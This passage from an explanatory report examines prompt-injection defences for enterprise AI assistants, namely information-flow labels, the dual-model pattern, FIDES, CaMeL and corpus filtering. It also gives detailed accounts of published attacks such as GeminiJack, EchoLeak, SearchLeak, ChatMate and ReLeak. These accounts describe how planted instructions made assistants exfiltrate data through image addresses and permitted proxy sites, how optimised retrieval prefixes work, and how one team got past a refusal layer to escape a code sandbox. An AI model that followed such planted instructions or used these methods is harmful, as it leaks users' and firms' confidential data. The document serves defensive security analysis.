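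Displaying an answer that contains an image or link could send an outgoing request. Microsoft therefore suggests treating links to unapproved hosts as public channels. *SPA* (2026), a design for assistants that keep information between questions, also checks labels before display and removes only the items that fail.

Costa and colleagues count every passage in the prompt as an influence, including any that the model ignored, which makes the combining rule as coarse as the one for AI-written notes.

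A secrecy label can also be a list of permitted readers. Microsoft illustrates this with a leak that involves no attacker. Alex asks an agent to handle his unanswered mail, which includes a preview of the quarterly sales from Priya and a message from Marco, who may not see the figures yet. Once the agent has read both messages, only people who could read both may receive what it writes:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

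The engine blocks the agent from replying to Marco unless Alex approves. Ordinary permissions would not have prevented this leak, because Alex is allowed to read both messages. An injection filter would not have prevented it either, because it would have found nothing to flag.

### A second model for untrusted text

If the model that chooses actions reads a contract, every action it chooses afterwards counts as untrusted. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text and has no tools. Software stores the quarantined model's output under a name such as "$email-summary-1", and the privileged model can have that output displayed without reading it.

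Researchers at Google DeepMind identified a gap in the pattern. Willison (2025) recounts their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in a meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, but an instruction planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The document then goes to the attacker, even though the privileged model's plan matches what the user wanted.

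DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) closes the gap by adding labels to the two-model pattern:

1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program might fetch the notes, extract the address and send the document.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model wherever a step involves reading outside text.
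3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, calls these two records Sources and Readers. An address extracted from the notes inherits the notes' label.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy. It might send mail to a known, trusted address at once and ask the user about any other.

The quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own machine, and then the provider of the privileged model never has to receive the private text. The main burden is writing the policies and keeping them up to date. Willison doubts that ordinary users can do this, and says he finds such settings hard himself after two decades in application security. In a firm, administrators could maintain one set of policies for everyone.

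CaMeL's privileged model writes its program before the software fetches any data. Outside text can still determine which branch of the program runs, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, but it cannot add a branch. This design suits requests whose steps are clear in advance, but not "do whatever is due today on my task list", because the steps are in the list.

Microsoft's FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), which Costa and colleagues built, can handle some such requests because its model plans one step at a time. When a tool returns text that would make the session's label more restrictive, the software stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then pass the variable to another tool without reading it, have a quarantined model answer a question about it, or open it and accept tighter limits for the rest of the session.

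FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list. For example, the assistant that chases late deliveries could have the quarantined model read a supplier's message and return one of four words: shipped, delayed, disputed or other. The planning model sees only that word, which conveys at most two bits, and picks one of the firm's standard replies. The supplier can cause the quarantined model to return the wrong word, but cannot pass the planning model a command to attach the price list. The word is still untrusted, so the firm's policy has to make an explicit exception for such short results.

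### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. With GPT-4o, an ordinary agent carried out an attacker's goal in 152 cases. FIDES did so in 21 cases with its policy checks off and in none with them on. The ordinary agent also carried out no attacks once it had the same checks. The guarantee therefore comes from the checks, and hiding text in variables mainly helps the agent finish more of its work.

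AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every data field that any of the benchmark's attacks used. This made the labels as good as labels can be, and the result confirms that the rules work when the labels are right. The test does not measure what happens when some labels are wrong, as some will be when a firm labels 50,000 documents.

The checks are expensive in completed tasks. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

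| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

On a simple average of the four environments, the checks cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 84 to 42 per cent, and FIDES recovered only 8 percentage points of that loss. Many banking tasks consist of reading a file and following its instructions, which the trust rule forbids. In travel, where the policies allow most of the tools even after the agent has read untrusted text, FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. FIDES's travel score rose from 41 to 68 per cent with o1, a stronger reasoning model. Both models date from 2024, and current ones should make fewer such mistakes, but they will still fail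 the tasks that the rules prohibit.

Willison quotes the claim by CaMeL's developers that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) say that defences such as FIDES and CaMeL reduce task completion by up to 30 per cent. They argue that this comparison is unfair because the unprotected agent acts without supervision, while many real products ask a person before any action with consequences. They therefore counted approvals. With the model o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every such action required 48.2 approvals over the tasks it completed. Adding label checks, so that people approve only what the rules cannot clear, reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8. When no approvals were available, the agent that needed them for every such action completed 24.3 per cent of tasks, and FIDES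 completed 50.1 per cent.

This is a good argument for a firm whose alternative is having a person approve each step. It matters less to a firm that would be satisfied with Version 3, where employees send their own mail. The security results also assume that the person approving actions stops every attack, but in Anthropic's testing, people asked to approve dangerous commands mostly did not stop them. Microsoft researchers ran both sets of tests on their own company's system, so independent results would be useful.

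### How far the labels spread

Under the combining rule, a session's trust can fall but never recover, a problem that security researchers call label creep. If 10 per cent of documents are outside content and the retriever draws ten passages independently, the share of contexts that contain at least one outside passage is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

About two in three questions would turn the firm's assistant into Version 3. The chance of this happening at least once in a session of three such questions is 96 per cent. To keep the chance below 5 per cent for a single question, outside content could make up only about 0.5 per cent of the corpus.

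Real retrieval selects passages on the subject of the question, so the labels will restrict the personnel department less than the formula predicts and the purchasing department more. This is unfortunate because purchasing has the most use for an assistant that can write to suppliers.

Still, an untrusted label doesn't hinder an employee who only wants to read the answer. Suppose one request in five asks for an action and these requests retrieve outside content as often as the rest. The rules would then affect 13 per cent of all requests.

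A firm might try to limit the spread by dividing the work among several agents. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, without using a language model. They generated more than 9,000 artificial tasks made of linked tool calls, marked some calls as sensitive, and measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. The labels spread less when agents could pass results to each other directly. In a typical comparison with five agents, the share was about 5 percentage points higher when everything went through a central coordinator than under the best arrangement.

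Using more agents also reduced the spread, but somebody has to monitor every connection. If all agents can talk to each other, 5 agents have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190. Gregory and colleagues conclude that good design reduces the loss but cannot eliminate it. Their simulated agents keep every label permanently, which makes the spread worse than in an assistant that starts a new session for each question.

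### Finer labels, isolated reading and relabelling

Designers first suggest labelling data more finely. In a received email, the body is untrusted, but the mail server's timestamp may be reliable, so FIDES can label each field separately. For retrieved passages, Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and others that identifies which passages influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone. If the system retrieves an irrelevant, untrusted contract for a question about parental leave, the second answer is generated without it and stays trusted. The method cannot help when the question is about the contract, because the answer then depends on it.

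*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that how detailed the labels should be is an open question, because a model mixes text from many sources in one stream. It suggests labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each source. A system using these labels would block fewer harmless actions, but a wrong estimate could let an attack through, and the firm would lose the certainty that made labels attractive. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that existing tracking methods are slow, whether they run the model several times or keep data in variables.

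The system can keep the certainty by reading outside text in isolation. Willison describes a design in which a separate sub-agent reads each file and returns only whether it is relevant, so an instruction in one file can corrupt only the verdict on that file. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a sub-agent that reads outside text may keep its tools, because the labels restrict which ones it can use afterward. The simulation by Gregory and colleagues also supports isolation, since the labels spread less when a few agents handled all the sensitive calls.

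When the planning model needs the full text, a person can approve a change to the text's label. Researchers call this endorsement when the label changes from untrusted to trusted. Kolluri and colleagues built this into Prudentia, a successor to FIDES whose model is also given the rules and can take them into account when planning. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once and the agent can do all ten without further approval. With the model o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals across its completed tasks, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2 per cent, compared with 75.7 per cent for FIDES).

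One endorsement replaces ten approvals, but if the email contains a hidden eleventh instruction, the user has marked that as trusted too, and the trust rule will no longer stop it. The firm should therefore show the user the complete text, including anything invisible in the original, and reserve endorsement for short messages rather than, say, a 40-page contract. Costa and colleagues mention that an injection filter, instead of a person, could mark documents as trusted, but then the labels would not stop an attack that the filter missed.

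Kolluri and colleagues left out the equivalent for secrecy, which would be a general permission to treat confidential text as public. They prefer that a person approve each message, because whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on who will receive it. That seems right for the example firm's prices, which it may disclose to one supplier but not to that supplier's competitors.

### What developers can use in 2026

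Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in the Agent Framework as an experimental feature. This helps a firm that builds its own assistant in Python, the only language supported so far. By default, the software hides untrusted results from the main model and sends them to a quarantined one, which requires a second model call. Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on an experimental version for Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, but it does not yet cover every tool.

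The labels that these products assign by default need checking. According to the May announcement, the framework treated data as trusted and public if the developer forgot to label the tool it came from. Microsoft's documentation now gives the default as untrusted and public, which makes the trust label safer but leaves the secrecy label unchanged. If a developer connects the personnel files and forgets the secrecy label, the secrecy rule will let salaries go anywhere, leaving only the trust rule to stop them. GitHub's server labels everything from a private repository as trusted, so a contractor's text there would be treated as the firm's own.

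The framework can also run without blocking anything. A firm could connect its files, let staff work normally for a month, and then read the log of actions that the rules would have stopped. The firm would then have its own figure for label spread to use in place of the 65 per cent.

### What labels cannot catch

A label records where text came from and who may read it. If a supplier's contract falsely states that the firm agreed to a price rise, the assistant might repeat the claim to the purchasing manager. This breaks no rule, because the manager is allowed to read the contract. The screen can mark the answer as partly based on outside content, but the manager still has to find the false sentence.

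The same gap exists in messages that the rules allow. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks for a summary of three emails, one of which instructs the quarantined model to write an empty summary. The user chose the action and the recipient, so the rules let the empty message go out. They did not count such manipulated text as a successful attack, so the zero in their results excludes it. A firm could require trusted content as well as a trusted recipient, but then the assistant could never send a summary of outside mail.

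FIDES prevents an agent from copying confidential data directly into a message, but an observer can still infer some of it from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Costa and colleagues accept this risk because a stricter rule would forbid nearly every visible action after the agent has read something confidential. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects that an attacker can make such leaks efficient in systems where data can act as instructions. The danger is greatest when an assistant takes many actions that outsiders can observe, and a firm can reduce it by limiting the number of those actions.

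The rules also do not detect a bad decision made from trusted data. In one banking task, the user wanted a new password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. FIDES had hidden the transactions' descriptions because outsiders could have written them. GPT-4o never requested the descriptions. It flagged a payment as suspicious because it was large, and changed the password. The engine allowed the change because the model had read no untrusted data, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

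## Whether a corpus can be kept free of outside content

Version 2 of the example firm's assistant is safe only while its filter keeps out every supplier's contract. Recommending this design assumes that a firm can keep outsiders' text out of its corpus for years while thousands of new documents arrive. People who prefer to close the outbound channels or track where text comes from expect some outside text to get in whatever the firm does.

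### Routes of entry

Outsiders' text can reach an internal store in at least eight ways.

| Route | How the text gets in | What a filter can check |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Anyone who knows an employee's address can write | The sender's domain |
| Calendar invitations | The invitation puts its title and description in the calendar | The organiser's address |
| Shared files | An outsider shares a document with one employee | The owner's account |
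| Support tickets | Customers write them | The queue they came through |
| Job applications | Candidates upload CVs and letters | The recruitment system |
| Saved web pages | An employee saves a page or pastes from it | Often only the employee's name |
| System logs | Software records text from a visitor's request | The program that wrote the log |
| Stolen accounts | The attacker writes as the employee | Nothing, since the credentials are valid |

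Mail, invitations, shared files, tickets and applications normally arrive with a record of where they came from, so software can use a rule to block those from outside. The rule has to cover all of these types, but Microsoft's setting for external senders covers only mail. Saved pages, logs and messages from stolen accounts are harder to block because their recorded source is an employee or the firm's own software.

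Some of these routes are easy to overlook. Tenable's *The Trifecta* reports that attackers could inject instructions into Google's Gemini Cloud Assist through logs, and could reach another part of Gemini by manipulating a user's browser history. The security company Miggo found a case in which the attacker used a calendar invitation. According to TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites to steal*, Gemini then created a new event whose description summarized the user's private meetings. Many companies' calendar settings would have let the attacker read that event. Miggo has confirmed that the problem no longer exists.

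The firm could clean web pages instead of excluding them, but some planted instructions may still work. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, built a test corpus of 6,200 pages in the style of social media and planted instructions in places such as hidden text, image descriptions and invisible characters. Without defences, the models followed the instruction for 24.9 per cent of questions. Removing hidden elements reduced this to 13.1 per cent. When Guo and Wei also normalised unusual characters and required a citation for every sentence of the answer, the rate fell to 4.7 per cent.

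A saved page remains outside content after cleaning, because cleaning software does not remove instructions in the visible text, which look like ordinary content. About half of the attacks that still worked used such instructions. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may be out of date, but newer models would not help cleaning software recognise a visible instruction.

Even a corpus with no outside content would not have stopped SearchLeak, because the attacker put the instruction in a link rather than a document.

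### GeminiJack

Gemini Enterprise is Google's assistant for companies, and it can search an organisation's mail, calendars and documents together. In December 2025 the security company Noma Security published an attack on it called GeminiJack. Paganini (2025), in *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*, reproduces Noma's description, which has four steps:

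1. The attacker writes a normal-looking document, invitation or email and shares it with someone in the organisation. It contains an instruction to search for sensitive terms and put the results in the address of an image on the attacker's server.
2. An employee searches for something routine, such as budget plans for the fourth quarter.
3. The retriever returns the attacker's document along with the firm's own. Gemini treats the instruction as a legitimate request and searches all the connected sources it has permission to read.
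4. Gemini includes the image in its answer, and the employee's browser sends the results to the attacker when it tries to load the image.

According to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*, the employee did not have to open the planted item and still received the information they had asked for. In Noma's example, the attacker shares a document about budgets without sending a notification. Nobody at the firm decides to add it to the corpus, and perhaps nobody knows it exists.

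Noma's researchers, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, say that organisations choose in advance which sources the system may search, and that it then has access to them for every question. An administrator who connects the firm's mail therefore lets anyone who knows an employee's email address add text to the corpus.

Noma warns of larger thefts than it tested. Its report says one injection could take years of email, a full calendar and entire document stores. But Sasi Levi, who leads Noma's security research, says in TechNadu's *New AI-Native Threat* that the team extracted lengthy emails and did not check the maximum size. A web address can hold only so much text, so taking a whole archive would probably require many requests.

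Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma's description of the attack was accurate. Noma reported the flaw to Google on the day it found it. Paganini gives that day as "05/06/25", which some outlets read as 6 May and others as 5 June. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* reports that Google had resolved the flaw by November. OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) classes the case as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had reported actual harm.

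Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search, a related product that had the same flaw, work with their retrieval and indexing systems. It also separated the two products, which no longer share model-driven workflows. Noma says the fix addresses the confusion of instructions with content, but Levi told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details. Google may have blocked this particular attack without making its model generally able to tell instructions from content, so customers should not assume that outsiders' documents are now harmless.

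For a firm that relies on excluding outside content, the case shows the risk of filtering one source at a time. A rule that blocked external mail would still have let the attacker use an invitation or a shared document.

### Slack AI in 2024

In an older case, the attacker already had an account. Slack AI answers employees' questions from the messages in Slack, a workplace chat program. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* (Willison, 2024) describes Slack AI's corpus as the public and private data a user is allowed to access, plus uploaded documents.

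PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* reports that any member of a workspace could plant an instruction. The attacker created a public channel with no other members and posted the instruction there. The victim did not have to join, because Slack AI searched every public channel in the workspace. Slack AI could then apply the instruction to anything the victim could read, including private channels closed to the attacker.

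In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user had saved an API key, a password that programs use, in a private channel. When the user asked Slack AI for the key, it retrieved both the user's private message and the attacker's message. It answered with what looked like an error message and a link for logging in again, and the link's address contained the key. If the user clicked the link, the attacker received the key. The answer cited only the user's own message, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results, so the user would have had trouble finding out what had happened.

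Slack at first judged the evidence insufficient and replied that members were meant to be able to search public channels. After PromptArmor published its findings, Slack released a patch on 20 August 2024. Slack (2024) described the circumstances as "very limited and specific" because the attacker needed an existing account in the same workspace. That requirement reduces the number of possible attackers but doesn't limit the data they could have reached. Slack also said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

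Slack AI also began searching uploaded files on 14 August, after PromptArmor had finished testing. PromptArmor thought it highly likely that an attacker no longer needed an account, since an employee might download a PDF containing hidden instructions and upload it to Slack.

The permission check worked correctly throughout. It tested whether the victim could read the public channel, which every member could. But the attack depended on who could write there. A firm that wants to keep outside content out of its corpus therefore has to control write access to each source as strictly as most firms control read access.

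### Whether the retriever finds planted text

A planted instruction has no effect until the retriever returns it, and an attacker usually cannot see the corpus or the employee's question. Chang, Bao and colleagues argue in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) that earlier experiments mostly avoided this problem. Some had the user ask about the latest email, which was the malicious one, and others used a corpus that contained only the malicious text.

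Chang and colleagues split the planted text into an instruction and a short prefix whose only job is to get the text retrieved. For an expected question q and an instruction d, a program looks for the prefix x that maximises

f(x) = cos(E(q), E(x ‖ d)),

where E is the embedding model and x ‖ d is the prefix followed by the instruction. The program starts with random sequences of tokens, scores them, and draws new ones that resemble the best. It needs access to the embedding model, which many providers sell as a service, but not to the corpus or to the model that writes the answer.

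They tested the method on 11 public collections with between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 questions per collection, they planted one text and checked whether the retriever returned it among the top five results. Without a prefix, it never did. A prefix of three tokens raised the average rate across the collections to 28 per cent, five tokens to 63 per cent and ten tokens to 94 per cent.

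Competition from genuine documents made the attack less likely to succeed, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. On MS MARCO, the largest collection, the attack succeeded with ten tokens only 74 per cent of the time. In that collection, the fifth-best genuine document had a similarity to the question of about 0.82 where the attack failed and about 0.75 where it succeeded. An attacker would therefore find it harder to target a question on which the example firm has dozens of relevant memos than one on which it has a single short note.

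The attack is cheap. A prefix for one question cost 21 cents with embedding models from OpenAI or Voyage AI, and 76 cents with the most expensive model tested. At the lower price, a supplier could prepare texts for 100 common questions for $21.

Chang and colleagues also tried three defences at the retrieval stage:

- Rewording the employee's question lowered the retrieval rate by less than 10 percentage points on most collections. When the attack program prepared for several wordings at once, the rate recovered completely.
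- A filter for unnatural text initially detected the prefixes, which are often strings of unrelated words. Repeating the malicious text made it look more predictable to the filter than genuine documents.
- Deleting random tokens had little effect, because a few surviving tokens of the prefix were often enough.

Chang and colleagues planted single emails among real messages from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, to see what happens after retrieval. They used ten questions based on one employee's mail, and the assistant retrieved the planted email in nearly every run. A single agent using GPT-4o ran a malicious program in no more than 4 per cent of attempts, but in a system of several cooperating agents, the best version of the attack got the program to run and send out private login keys 80 per cent of the time. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the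 program had never seen the email, so it accepted the program as a request from a trusted teammate. Current models may refuse more often than GPT-4o, but the retrieval results do not depend on the model that writes the answer.

How well the prefixes work depends on the embedding model. Prefixes tuned on a small Qwen model worked only 10 per cent of the time on OpenAI's, although prefixes tuned on OpenAI's averaged 74 per cent across the models tested. An attacker who does not know which embedding model a firm uses has to guess. Chang and colleagues did not test hybrid search, which combines vectors with keywords, or rerankers, and many document assistants use one or both. Keyword search alone does not keep planted pages out, since they usually reached the top ten in tests by Zhou and colleagues, but a combination of methods might.

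The zero for text without a prefix is also a poor guide for the example firm. The planted instruction in that test had nothing to do with the question, while a supplier's contract matches any question about that supplier. GeminiJack needed only a document about budgets. In four of the five tasks with Enron's mail, repeating the expected question at the start of the text was enough. PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants false answers, used this technique earlier. Retrieval is a real obstacle for a stranger who sends one unsolicited email and hopes that someone asks the right question, but it hardly hinders a supplier, a customer or a job applicant, because employees have good reason to look up their documents.

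### Insiders as authors

Patil's proof implies that author records cannot keep out what a dishonest employee writes. An insider can already copy the files they are allowed to open, so prompt injection is useful to them mainly for reaching files they cannot open. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* describes the Slack AI case as an attack of this kind, in which a user could deliver phishing links into private channels they had not joined. PromptArmor's demonstration also extracted a secret from such a channel.

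Version 2 would be open to the same attack. Suppose a clerk adds an instruction to a staff page on parental leave. A personnel manager later asks the assistant about leave, and the retriever returns that page along with confidential notes on an employee. If the model follows the instruction, it can mail the notes to the clerk's private address. By Meta's definition, the assistant has processed an untrustworthy input, even though every document in the session has an accurate record of its author and the configuration is still nominally BC.

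The firm can limit this by choosing whose text an assistant can search based on which data is at risk. An assistant that handles personnel files could search only text written by the personnel department and a few approved publishers, such as the legal team. The clerk's page would then never enter the manager's session, and most insiders who could still plant text would be people who can open the files anyway. The assistant, which already lacks the suppliers' documents, would be able to answer even fewer questions.

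Stolen accounts call for the same restriction and are probably a more common problem than dishonest employees, because an outsider using an employee's account doesn't risk being dismissed if the document's history identifies the account's owner.

### What an audit could establish

How much of a real corpus is outside content? The example firm's 10 per cent is invented, and the true figure could be much higher for a firm that connects mail. An organisation can find out by drawing files at random and having people trace who wrote each one, including any pasted passages. The margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is roughly

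± 1.96 √(s(1 − s)/n),

where s is the share of sampled files that contain outside text and n is the number of files. With 400 files and a share of 10 per cent, the margin is about 3 percentage points. The auditors should also sample the passages that the assistant retrieves for real questions, because a small number of contracts may account for a large part of what the purchasing department reads.

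A second audit should sample only files that the filter has admitted. If nine of 300 contained a supplier's words, the firm could expect about 1,350 such files among its 45,000 staff documents. Nearly all would be harmless, but each would have passed the filter in a way that an attacker could use deliberately.

Testing an author-lineage filter directly requires documents that the testers know to be outside content. If the filter blocks all 300 documents in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. The filter would have to block about 3,000 out of 3,000 to lower that limit to 0.1 per cent.

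Testers should report a separate miss rate for each route, because an attacker can choose the route. A filter might miss one external email in 1,000 but one in five web passages that employees paste into their notes. Because a firm receives far more email than its employees paste from the web, the average miss rate would be low, but an attacker who could get an employee to copy from a web page would still get past the filter one time in five. In the experiment by He, the successful attacks were also concentrated in one route: every attack that got past the list of approved documents used the merged descriptions.

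## Whether closed outbound channels stay closed

The case for Version 3 depends on its outbound channels staying closed, because the firm lets the assistant read the malicious contract and relies on no data leaving afterwards. People who would rather exclude outside content can reply that vendors have also tried to close channels, yet researchers have kept getting data out. Their main evidence is five attacks that security companies published between June 2025 and December 2026, one on ChatGPT and four on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches a company's mail, files and chats.

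### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, published in June 2025, began with an email that the attacker could send from any address. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) reports that the email got past Microsoft's injection classifier by phrasing its instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioning an AI system. The email was long, and each section began as a guide to a common staff topic, such as onboarding or leave. Ravia's team, Aim Labs, did not know how Copilot's retriever worked, but assumed it would split the email into chunks that each matched different questions. In their tests, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

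The instructions told the model to add the most sensitive item in its context to a web address. That context could include the conversation so far and anything Copilot had fetched from the employee's mailbox, files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats.

Microsoft had several controls to keep such an address from reaching an outside server. Software removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, but it missed a form of Markdown in which the address is written separately from its link or image. The browser still would not load an image from the attacker's server, because the page's content security policy did not list that server. But the policy did list 29 other sites or groups of sites, and 11 of these entries covered every subdomain of a site.

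Aim Labs searched the permitted sites for a service that would fetch any address it received. One SharePoint service did, but the victim first had to accept an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. The policy permitted that site because SharePoint hosts its customers under a shared domain. A Microsoft Teams service did the same without an invitation. The browser requested an image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and a Teams server then fetched an address on the attacker's server that contained the stolen text.

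Aim Labs had told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. According to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), Aim Labs published the details only after Microsoft had dealt with it. Ravia does not describe the fix, but reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers. He also writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. This appears to conflict with Aim Labs' other page on EchoLeak, which mentions a setting to ignore external mail.

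### ZombieAgent

OpenAI let ChatGPT open a web address only in the exact form it had received, so the model could not add private text to the end. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how an attacker could get around this rule with a fixed list of addresses, one for each letter, each digit and the space. The model spelled out the private text by opening the addresses in the right order.

Leaking a 2,000-character memo takes 2,000 requests, so the method suits passwords and prices better than documents. Embrace The Red suggests refusing repeat fetches, which would stop a simple version of the attack at the first repeated letter. However, the attacker could supply several addresses for each letter.

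The instructions arrived in an email and took effect when the user asked ChatGPT to do something with their Gmail account. SecurityWeek reports that the data left through OpenAI's own servers and that the attack could reach the victim's inbox and address book. OpenAI patched the flaw on 16 December 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, describes the fix as a restriction on opening links from emails. That would fit OpenAI's later check on whether an address was already public.

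### SearchLeak

A year after EchoLeak, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described an attack that needed one click and no planted document. Copilot's enterprise search page can take a search term from its web address. The model treated this text as instructions, so an attacker could write a command into a link and send it by mail or chat. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so anti-phishing software was unlikely to block it.

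The attack could reach anything the employee had permission to open, including mail, meeting notes and files in SharePoint and OneDrive. In the demonstration, Copilot found one email and put only its subject line into the address of an image. Even a subject line can be valuable, because some services put login codes there.

Two controls should have stopped the image from carrying the title out. Copilot's software marked the answer as plain code so that the browser would not load anything in it, but only after the model had finished writing, and by then the browser had already requested the image. The content security policy restricted that request to permitted sites, but Bing was one of them, as it had been on the list that Aim Labs published in 2025. Bing's image search accepts a picture's address and has a Bing server fetch the picture, so the server delivered the title to the attacker.

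Varonis says the attack needed all three weaknesses, so Microsoft could have stopped it by fixing any one of them. Microsoft patched the flaw the week before Varonis published, according to an article reposted on SoylentNews. Varonis does not say which part Microsoft changed or whether anyone had used the attack. The Hacker News reports in *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) that Microsoft rated the flaw critical but gave it a severity score of 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

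Varonis had already used a similar link in Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot, and was surprised that the method also worked on the enterprise search page. Reprompt got past another partial control. According to The Hacker News, a safeguard against leaks checked only the first request, so the attackers instructed Copilot to do everything twice.

In August 2026 Varonis published CoSnitch, a third attack through a link, again on the consumer version of Copilot. Copilot's own feature for fetching web pages sent the data out, in a request that looked like one Copilot would make to summarise a page. Xakep's *Уязвимости в Microsoft Copilot позволяли извлекать данные из подключенных приложений* (2026) reports that Varonis told Microsoft about the flaw in December 2025. Microsoft added some protection in February and finished the fix on 18 August, about eight months after the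 report. How much an attacker could take depended on what the user had connected. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, if the user had connected no apps, the attacker could take only what the user had shared with Copilot in conversation.

### ChatMate

When an employee asks for a chart or an analysis of a spreadsheet, Copilot writes Python code and runs it in a sandbox, which Microsoft had isolated from the network. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes how Lahav's team at the security company Rubrik escaped the sandbox with ChatMate, which used Copilot's tool for running code.

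Lahav's team hid the instructions in a document that the victim gave to Copilot. A safety layer refused code for inspecting the sandbox, so the team compressed the code and presented it as data for a speed test. Copilot usually decompressed and ran it, though in rare cases it looked at the contents first and refused. After the code ran, the team gained full control inside the sandbox and broke through to the computer that hosted it.

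This second step mattered because the sandbox had no internet access but the computer running it did, as Lahav told reporters at a briefing in Tokyo in November 2026 (HeadTopics, *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出*). He blamed the escape on the sandbox exposing more functions than it needed.

The result was a two-way channel through which an attacker could type a question to the victim's Copilot, read the complete answer and decide what to ask next. In the demonstration, the attacker asked for every document containing a password and for summaries of private meetings, while the victim saw only a harmless answer about the uploaded file. An attacker with such a channel does not have to guess in advance what the firm holds. Lahav acknowledges that Reprompt had a similar exchange of requests and answers, but Reprompt used internet access that Microsoft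 had deliberately given Copilot.

Rubrik reported the flaw in February 2026. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in April, so customers had nothing to install. It also paid a $48,000 reward. HeadTopics mentions no attack on a real customer.

### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, Aim Labs, now part of the security company Cato Networks, published *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), its successor to EchoLeak. *ReLeak* covers three ways of getting data out of Copilot. The team found them using AI agents that wrote and tested malicious prompts.

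All three attacks began with an email. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the employee did not have to open it, click anything or approve an action, because Copilot read the email while handling an ordinary request. Copilot rejected the email's instruction when it was worded as a direct command but complied when it was presented as a business requirement of the task, according to Cato's report, quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*. Rahman and Kim found the same weakness when they reworded their attacks. The attacks could again reach any data the employee had permission to open.

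In the first route, Copilot put confidential text into an image's address, and Bing fetched the image from the attacker's server. TechRadar names Teams as the service, but Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* name Bing. In either case, the browser's list of permitted sites did not restrict requests from Microsoft's own server.

In the second route, Copilot generated a document containing a link with the stolen text in its address and saved it to OneDrive or SharePoint. A Microsoft service that inspects stored files then visited the link. Nobody had to open the document, and Punto Informatico reports that the service could visit the link after the conversation had ended. This route worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.

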